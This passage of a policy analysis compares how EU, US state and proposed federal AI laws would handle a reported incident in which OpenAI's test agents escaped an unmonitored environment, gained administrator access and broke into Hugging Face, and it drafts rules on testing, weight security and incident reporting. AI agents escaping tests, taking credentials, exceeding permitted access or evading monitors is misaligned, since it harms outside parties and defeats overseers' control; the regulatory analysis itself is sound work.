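None of the five regimes explicitly requires developers to keep their models from breaking into other people's computers. Laws on computer crime and compensation may still apply, and the Illinois Act provides that its duties add to those under other laws.

The three states' laws and the FRONTIER Act require a developer to follow its own safety framework, so a breach would depend on what OpenAI had promised. The unmonitored ExploitGym runs would have broken a promise to monitor every internal test of a powerful model. They might not have broken a promise of "appropriate" monitoring, because OpenAI could argue that it had tested the environment beforehand and had no reason to expect an escape.

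Companies' duties under EU law don't depend on such promises. If the exemption doesn't apply, the Commission could argue that OpenAI failed to mitigate a systemic risk by running a highly capable model with reduced safeguards and no monitoring. It could also argue that OpenAI's cybersecurity was inadequate, because agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. OpenAI could reply that its agents exploited previously unknown flaws.

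| Regime | Was a duty breached? | Was the event reportable? | Deadline and recipient | Who could order a halt? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Arguably, unless the research exemption applies | Probably, with the same exception | Five days under the Code, to the AI Office | The Commission can restrict a model on the market, but its power over internal tests is unclear | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
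| California | Only if OpenAI broke its own framework | Doubtful | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Only if OpenAI broke its own framework | Doubtful | 72 hours, to the state's financial regulator | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | Only if OpenAI broke its own framework | Doubtful | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and Attorney General | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
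| FRONTIER Act | Only if OpenAI broke its own framework or reported late | Yes, as a loss of control | 72 hours, to the Under Secretary | The Secretary of Commerce, if there was an imminent catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation per day |

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission is the only one of these authorities known to be pursuing the incident under an AI law. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

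dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models had attacked outsiders. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents that day, according to the European Commission. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

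Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has said the AI Office's requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of, and in July OpenAI would have had to answer no. That question is much more specific than anything in Article 55.

The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was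 assessing the companies' replies.

### Recognising a breach and proving it

A duty is enforceable only if officials can recognise a breach, can obtain evidence of it and have enough staff to use that evidence. The penalty must also matter to the developer, and the remedy must come soon enough to help.

The three state laws set exact reporting deadlines, but a missed deadline is easy to recognise only once everyone agrees that the event was reportable. In the Hugging Face incident, the developer first has to decide whether a vague clause about deception and catastrophic risk applies. The federal deadline is no more precise, but the federal duty would be easier to enforce because a loss of control is easier to establish than a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

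The evidence available to officials also varies widely. In Illinois, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it, so a developer could comply in a paragraph. The Attorney General would have to seek the technical records by other means, such as a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require more information by regulation.

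The AI Office can demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can interview company staff during investigations (Fortune, 2026). These powers matter because voluntary access can be slow. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. A regulator investigating an escaped model could need the model's logs within days, before they are routinely deleted.

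### Who would do the work

The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the whole office had 145 staff in late July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Agence Europe had reported similar figures a month earlier, with 40 of 140 staff working on AI safety.

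If the evaluation unit split into six teams of six, and each team did nothing but examine developers for three months apiece, the unit could finish 24 examinations a year. That is fewer than the number of companies that received the August requests. A full examination may also take longer than three months, since METR needed 11 weeks to study a single question at Anthropic.

Like Pour Demain, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI has criticized the AI Office's staffing. She told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If the unit limited itself to six developers, it could assign each a permanent team of six, about the size of METR's team inside Anthropic. But a less prominent developer could then release a dangerous model while nobody was monitoring it.

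The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the AI Office. Fortune describes the expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that it depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 joined the evaluation unit, it would have only 74 people, and the Commission would have to find candidates whose skills AI companies pay very well for.

The American authorities would start with less capacity to enforce the rules. Illinois assigns the review of incident reports to an agency that mainly handles emergencies and homeland security. Developers' fees could pay for specialists, but the state's Act gives the agency no power to test a model, so those specialists would have little to examine beyond redacted audits and short incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials more duties but would not secure the budget to carry them out.

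### Whether breaking the law would pay

A company that cared only about money would compare the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

"Detection" here means that a regulator discovers the breach, proves it and collects the fine. Consider a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day. Suppose properly isolating and monitoring its internal tests would cost $40 million in computing, staff time and delays, which is less than one day's revenue. The $40 million figure is invented.

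| Law | Maximum fine | Expected penalty at 10% detection | Expected penalty at 50% detection | Detection rate at which the penalty equals the $40 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | None |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million | None |
| FRONTIER Act, 30-day violation | $30 million | $3 million | $15 million | None |
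| FRONTIER Act, one-year violation | $365 million | $36.5 million | $182.5 million | 11% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $60 million | $300 million | About 7% |

The first Illinois fine equals about 26 minutes of the developer's revenue. Even if it were certain to be caught, the developer would save $39 million by breaking the rule. The Attorney General could allege several violations at once, but the fines would total $40 million only if there were 14 violations, each fined at the maximum.

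The federal fine depends on how long a violation lasts, so it suits continuing failures, such as operating for a year without an auditor, better than short ones. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's report would have been about 53 days late by July 21 under the late-May reading, and the maximum fine would have been roughly $53 million. Under the narrower reading, a report on July 21 would have been on time, with no fine. The definition of loss of control could therefore affect the fine more than the daily rate does.

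The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter a developer even if detection is fairly unlikely, but the Commission may hesitate to impose it. After the Commission fined Google about $1 billion in July under a different law, Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. If companies think political pressure has cut the chance of a full fine from 20% to 5%, the expected penalty falls from $120 million to $30 million, which is less than the developer would save.

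These figures leave out an incident's other consequences for the developer. OpenAI paused part of its training afterwards, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company described the cost and delays as significant, and the losses may well have exceeded any fine under the state laws. A developer also risks lawsuits and losing customers, so it has reasons to prevent an attack even where the fines are trivial.

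Those same costs give it a reason to hide an incident that nobody else has noticed. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long. But no outsider could see the agents' earlier activity inside OpenAI's network. If a developer expected to lose $100 million in business by reporting something similar, a $1 million fine for silence would do little to deter it.

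### Whether a remedy could come in time

No regulator could have stopped the intrusion by reacting to it. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and OpenAI's alert came eight days later. Reporting deadlines of 72 hours or five days would have started only after that alert. An official would have read the report after OpenAI had begun shutting the tests down.

A regulator could still have prevented a repeat, but not under every law. The three state laws give regulators no power to halt a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's internal use as well as its sale, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Theft of test answers might not qualify as such a risk, but the agents' abilities might.

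The Commission can impose fines, request a recall and, in urgent cases, order interim measures. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, understated these powers when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its power ultimately amounts to fines. His criticism is stronger for internal tests. OpenAI wasn't planning to sell the research model, so keeping it off the European market would have achieved nothing.

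OpenAI controlled the quickest remedies. It now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A government can't act that fast, but it could have had a role earlier in July, when OpenAI restarted its tests. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, and by July 8 its agents were running again and had regained access to the internet. None of the five regimes would have required OpenAI to get permission before restarting.

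## What it would take to write prescriptive rules

A one-sentence law would have covered OpenAI's restart in July: after a model escapes a test, the developer shall not resume the test until the regulator agrees. Rules about a model's capabilities are much harder to write, because someone has to choose the tests and the pass mark in advance. Whether a rule is worth writing depends on how often officials would use it, how soon it would go out of date, and how well they could supervise developers without it.

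### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed this choice as an economic one. He uses "standard" for what other writers call a principle, so the word has nothing to do with technical standards here. A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem and settle the content before anyone acts. A principle costs more to apply, because each company has to work out what it means and an official may have to do the same work again. The rule is cheaper overall if

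W_r + n × A_r < W_p + n × A_p

where W is the cost of writing the law, A is the cost of applying it once, n is the number of times it applies, and r and p stand for the rule and the principle. Rearranged, the rule pays if

n > (W_r − W_p) / (A_p − A_r)

Suppose a rule on biological testing costs $30 million to write and a principle costs $2 million. Applying the principle to each release costs $1.5 million in lawyers, experts and officials' time, while applying the rule costs $500,000. The rule saves $1 million per release, so it would recover its extra $28 million after 28 releases. Six developers that each put out five new models or major updates a year would reach that number in about 11 months, so having few developers isn't a major obstacle. But if the tests became obsolete after six months, the rule would apply to only 15 releases before officials had to rewrite it, and it would cost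 more than it saved.

The inequality leaves out mistakes. A rule can forbid safe models and permit dangerous ones, and a single catastrophe would outweigh any saving in legal fees. Principles lead to mistakes too, partly because a developer knows better than the regulator what a safeguard would cost. If the law requires "reasonable" measures, the developer can exaggerate that cost each time officials apply the law, whereas with a specific rule it can do so only while they are writing the rule.

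Kaplow separates when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A speed limit that varied with the weather and the weight of the car would be complicated, but the driver could still look it up beforehand. The EU's Code of Practice is also detailed, but it leaves the acceptable level of risk to be decided later.

### The Financial Services Authority before the 2008 crisis

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated the country's banks, was the best-known advocate of principles. Its 11 broad principles for businesses included a duty to treat customers fairly. It argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms selling people unsuitable financial products, and that principles would last longer in a changing market. But it also kept detailed rules, and its handbook still ran to several thousand pages.

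*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) identified seven paradoxes in this approach. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, wrote it as the financial crisis unfolded.

- **Interpretation:** a principle can make a duty clearer to managers and less clear to their lawyers.
- **Communication:** it can express the purpose of a rule, yet still hinder communication between the regulator and firms.
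- **Compliance:** firms are free to innovate, but may behave cautiously because they don't know what officials will accept.
- **Enforcement:** officials have more discretion, but may use it timidly if politicians don't support tough action.
- **Internal management:** the approach gives compliance departments more to do, and weak ones can't cope.
- **Ethics:** it can encourage an ethical culture, but it also asks firms to treat compliance as a risk to manage, which can stifle that culture.
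- **Trust:** it can build trust between regulator and firm, but doesn't work unless they already trust each other.

Black recommends using both principles and detailed rules. She doesn't conclude that detailed rules are better, since they run into many of the same problems as principles. Some areas need detailed rules as well as principles, and the principles are needed to stop firms from exploiting gaps in the rules.

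The case of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, shows how little supervision could accompany the principles. The FSA's plan called for "close and continuous" monitoring of the bank. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reported that the FSA's internal auditors found only eight of these monitoring meetings between January 2005 and August 2007, or about one every four months. Three people had headed the responsible department in two and a half years, and none had met the bank, according to the Birmingham Post. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, wrote that the FSA as a whole believed far more monitoring was going on. In March 2008, Mondo Visione reported that the FSA's board had responded by promising stronger supervision and reaffirming its support for principles.

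The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed that October, and the government put £45.5 billion into it. The FSA's supervisors had mostly followed its approach as designed, so this time the design was at fault. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the FSA's own report, describes how the regulator had too few specialists, gave too little attention to whether banks could pay their debts as they fell due, and faced political pressure for a "light touch". In 2005 the FSA's chairman had assured the prime minister that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources American regulators devoted to banks of similar size.

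The FSA punished nobody at the top of RBS. The bank had bought much of a Dutch rival, ABN AMRO, which had given it little more information than "two lever arch folders and a CD". The FSA's lawyers thought a case over this would almost certainly fail, because no code defined adequate research before a takeover and other companies did as little in contested bids. An AI developer accused of testing too little could likewise argue in its defence that "adequate" has no agreed meaning and that its competitors test no more than it does.

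But precise rules failed at RBS too. The international minimum for capital, the money a bank needs to absorb losses, was easy to check but so low that RBS could operate with dangerously little. Under the definition that regulators adopted later, its main capital ratio at the end of 2007 was about 2%, according to the FSA, while the new standard would require at least 9.5%. Had that standard been in force, RBS couldn't have launched the takeover.

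After the crisis, the FSA changed its supervision much more than its rulebook. Black reports that the agency increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began interviewing candidates for senior jobs at banks, rejecting 25 of 332 by January 2010. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The case is good evidence that principles fail without close supervision, but much weaker evidence that they work with it, because the FSA began supervising banks closely only after the worst of the crisis.

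### Principles first, then rules

Schuett and colleagues try to avoid the FSA's mistake. They recommend that legislators begin with broad duties, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and have regulators and independent experts closely oversee how developers meet them. They suggest that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build expertise and write more rules as good practice became clear.

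American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules to a more principle-based approach. But nuclear regulators had in-house experts to write the original rules, and AI regulators have few such experts.

Schuett and colleagues also consider nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper and judge how specific the law on each should be. They stress that they are quite uncertain about the exact positions. Six of their judgements are:

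| Practice | How specific the law should be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a safety framework | Broad for now | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Broad, even in technical standards | The best way of drawing out a model's abilities differs between models |
| Preventing misuse | Quite broad | The best techniques keep changing, though a standard could require a certain level of resistance to attack |
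| Protecting model weights | In between | National security experts know a lot about theft, but less about attacks specific to AI |
| Letting outsiders report ordinary software flaws | Fairly specific | Software companies already run reward schemes that AI developers could copy |
| Reporting information to government | Quite specific | Officials already know roughly what to ask for |

The two practices most directly concerned with catastrophic capabilities, safety frameworks and testing, come out as the least suitable for rules.

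### Seven assumptions, two years later

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions listed in 2024 by Schuett and colleagues, who accept that a regime with more rules might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong.

The first is that people understand the risks poorly and that the risks change quickly. This still holds, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The second point, that many safety practices are new, is weaker than it was, because developers can now draw on the Code of Practice and METR's reviews. But assessors still can't tell how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and Europe's standards for high-risk AI are mostly unfinished.

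The third assumption is that developers are best placed to invent safety methods, because they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. Some of that advantage comes from developers' control over who gets access. METR's attempt to get past Anthropic's monitoring showed that an outsider with access can also find weaknesses. A law that opened developers' systems to more outsiders would make the assumption less true.

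The fourth assumption is that developers' incentives differ from the public's. OpenAI's quick restart of its unmonitored tests in July supports this. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audits, so their interests don't always conflict with regulation. Schuett and colleagues admit that this assumption doesn't settle the choice between principles and rules. A company that puts profit first might abuse the freedom a principle gives it or look for loopholes in a rule.

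The fifth is that regulators lack expertise and information. In Europe, the point about information is out of date now that the AI Office has its enforcement powers, but regulators are still short of expertise. Illinois officials lack both, and the reports they read will be redacted.

The sixth assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The whole proposal depends on this assumption, but it has the least support. Auditors of online platforms mostly avoided judging whether safeguards were good enough. The Federal Aviation Administration had far more expertise than any AI regulator and still approved the 737 MAX. In the RBS case, the FSA's lawyers had plenty of evidence but no agreed standard to judge it against. Judging may still be easier than writing rules, but it is harder than the proposal suggests.

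The last is that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can afford the lawyers, but smaller companies may not be able to. More of them will become subject to the EU's duties as more models pass its compute threshold.

The assumptions about the science have held up better than those about oversight. A government that adopts the proposal's broad duties without its close supervision is regulating roughly as the FSA did in 2006.

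### A draft rule on biological misuse

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The draft below turns that duty into a prescriptive rule for risks involving biological weapons. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Blank | Draft wording | Can anyone fill it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer shall have a frontier model tested before releasing it, before giving it to more than 100 employees, and before connecting it to laboratory equipment. | Yes. Inspectors can date all three events. |
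| Version | The developer shall supply the exact version it plans to release and a copy without safeguards, and keep both for five years. | Yes. |
| Effort | Testers shall spend at least 1,000 hours drawing out the model's abilities with tools and further training, and continue until another 100 hours improves its score by less than two points. | Partly. Anyone can count hours, but nobody knows how many are enough. |
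| Tasks | Testers shall put 300 secret questions about listed pathogens to the unprotected copy. They shall also run a trial in which 400 novices attempt harmless laboratory procedures, half with that copy and half with a search engine. | Partly. The trial is feasible, but skill at a harmless procedure is an uncertain guide to skill at making a weapon. |
| Pass mark | The model passes if it answers no more than 30 questions correctly and the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, an increase of ten percentage points or more in novices' success rate. | No. Nobody can derive either number from the chance of an attack. |
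| Tester | The regulator shall assign two laboratories, pay them from a levy on developers, and count the results of every attempt. | Yes, if enough laboratories qualify. |
| Deadline | The laboratories shall send the regulator their full results at least 30 days before release or wider internal use. | Yes. |
| Consequence | A developer that goes ahead without a pass shall withdraw the model within 24 hours and pay 1% of its annual turnover. | Yes. |
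| Revision | The regulator shall review the tasks and the pass mark every six months. Both expire after 12 months. | Yes. |

Filling six of the nine blanks would take political decisions and some money. Science can partly fill two more. It can't fill the last, the pass mark, which determines whether the model is released to the public.

To calculate a pass mark, a regulator would need to estimate the chance of an attack, and that estimate would be as uncertain here as it would be for the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Schuett and colleagues advise against very specific rules when nobody understands the chain of events that leads to harm, as is the case here.

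A regulator could still pick a number by judgement. Legislatures set speed limits, such as 70 miles per hour, without deriving them from an exact number of acceptable deaths. But accident statistics show whether a speed limit is too high, and a regulator can't wait for statistics on biological attacks. It would have to choose a cautious figure, say openly that it was a judgement, and change it as laboratory evidence improved.

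The wording of the pass mark matters as well as the number. Suppose the rule blocked a model only if the trial found a statistically significant effect, and 10% of novices succeed with a search engine but 20% with the model. A trial with 200 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 50 in each group, the chance is below one in three, so a developer that could choose the trial's size would choose a small one.

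The draft avoids this by requiring the trial to rule out a large increase. If 10% of people succeed with the search engine and 12% with the model, the 95% confidence interval for the increase reaches about eight points when each group has 200 people, and the model passes that part of the test. With 50 in each group, the interval reaches about 14 points and the same model fails, which gives a developer good reason to want a large trial.

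The draft is also too strict in testing the model without safeguards, because it would block a knowledgeable model even if the safeguards worked perfectly. A second route could allow release if specialists spent a fixed number of hours attacking the protected version and got serious help fewer than a fixed number of times. Open-weight models should not qualify for this route, because anyone who downloads one can remove the safeguards. The second route would also need its own pass mark, which would be just as hard to justify as the first.

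### Easier rules for security and incidents

A rule on protecting model weights can rely on knowledge that already exists. It could say:

- The developer shall encrypt the weights wherever it stores or sends them.
- No employee shall be able to copy them without a second person's approval.
- The developer shall limit the data leaving its servers so that copying the whole model would take at least 30 days.
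- Once a year, a team that the regulator chooses shall try to steal a dummy file of the same size. If it succeeds, the developer shall fix the weakness within 30 days and pay for another attempt.

Stating the limit as 30 days, rather than as a transfer speed, helps keep the rule from becoming outdated, because the protection stays the same when a model's size changes. For a two-terabyte model, the limit works out to about 0.8 megabytes a second. If the law set that speed instead and the developer compressed the model to a quarter of its size, a thief could copy it in about a week. The least certain part of the rule is how skilled the attacking team should be, because its failure to steal the file would be weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would also fail.

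Incident reporting is easier still, since the rule needs only a clear list of events. The American state laws might have missed the attack on Hugging Face. A rule could instead require a report within 72 hours after any employee learns that a model has, without permission:

- connected to a network or computer outside its test environment;
- obtained or forged a password or other credential;
- switched off, avoided or deceived a monitoring system.

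An event would be reportable even if it hurt nobody, so the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's team noticed in late May would clearly have counted. To avoid swamping officials with trivial events, the rule could let developers use a monthly table for those that stayed inside their own network and ended within an hour. For anything more serious, it could also bar the developer from resuming the activity for five days after its report, unless the regulator agreed sooner. OpenAI's agents would then have stayed offline while somebody outside the company asked how they had reached the internet.

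Officials would still argue about some cases, such as whether a model had "permission" to use a password it found in a shared file. But they could settle those by looking at logs and instructions, without estimating the probability of a disaster.

### How a precise number ages

Compute thresholds are the clearest prescriptive element in today's frontier laws, and they are already ageing in two ways.

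As developers buy more computing power, a fixed threshold covers more models, including some well behind the frontier, and this is already happening in the EU.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers train a model with the same abilities using less computing than the threshold. Suppose these methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year.

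| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | Above the American threshold of 10^26? | Above the EU threshold of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

If the ability was dangerous in 2026, it would probably still be dangerous in 2029. The same threshold can therefore be too low for ordinary models and too high for dangerous ones, and raising or lowering it makes one of those errors worse.

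The definition used by Brundage and colleagues covers models no more than a year behind the state of the art, so it changes as the technology advances. But a developer can't be sure before training whether its model will qualify, because that depends partly on what competitors release. A dangerous model would also drop out of the definition once better ones had been available for a year.

A legislature could reduce the damage from an outdated threshold by using the threshold only to trigger an initial check. A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the regulator and run a few days of quick tests, and the heavier duties would apply only if the results justified them. The developer of a harmless model would then lose only a few days if the threshold were out of date. The regulator would also need the power to designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold, as the European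 Commission can.

### Box-ticking, and the duty behind the rule

A rule encourages companies to do only what it requires. Black uses the term "creative compliance" for following the form of a rule while avoiding its substance. Under the draft on biological misuse, a developer could remove everything about the listed pathogens from its training data but leave in material on their close relatives. The model would do well on the secret questions and might still help an attacker.

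Box-ticking can happen without bad intent, because staff who spend six weeks preparing for a compulsory test have six weeks less to look for dangers it doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise too. They want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them from gaming, rather than confirm the ones a company has picked. This makes cheating harder, but it also makes the rule less predictable, and predictability was one of the reasons for having the rule.

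Legislators have three main ways to limit the problem. One is to let the regulator amend the numbers and tasks without a new statute. Schuett and colleagues note that legislation usually takes longest to change, and that standards bodies can also be slow when many parties have to agree. A regulator could add a newly dangerous pathogen to the rules within weeks. Companies could reasonably object to rules that changed overnight, so ordinary amendments might need 60 days' notice. Emergency amendments might take effect sooner but lapse after six months.

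Expiry dates address the opposite danger, a regulator that does nothing. Before the financial crisis, regulators around the world believed their capital rules were state of the art. An expiry date would have forced somebody to defend the figures again, though it wouldn't have guaranteed a better answer. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

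If a rule expires before the regulator renews it and nothing takes its place, a developer that opposes testing would have a reason to delay the renewal. The law could remove that reason by providing that passing the expired rule's test no longer qualifies a new model for release, and that the regulator must approve each new model individually until it renews the rule. Developers would then press the regulator to renew the rule, but also to make it lenient.

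The third safeguard is a general duty to keep the risk acceptable, which still applies after a developer has passed every test. Suppose a model passes the draft rule, but the developer's own biologists find that it gives serious help with a pathogen that isn't on the list. The company could release the model if the rule were the only requirement, but the general duty would oblige it to act on what its staff had found. If it didn't, their messages would be the evidence against it.

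Developers can object that this takes away the certainty the rule was meant to provide, since a regulator could always claim afterwards that passing wasn't enough. The objection has some force. Black argues that principles don't survive under a regulator that punishes every minor breach, because firms demand detailed rules to protect themselves. A reasonable compromise is to treat a pass as a defence against fines only for dangers the developer didn't know about and couldn't reasonably have found. That would give developers some reason to avoid looking for dangers, so much would depend on how a regulator or court interpreted "reasonably".
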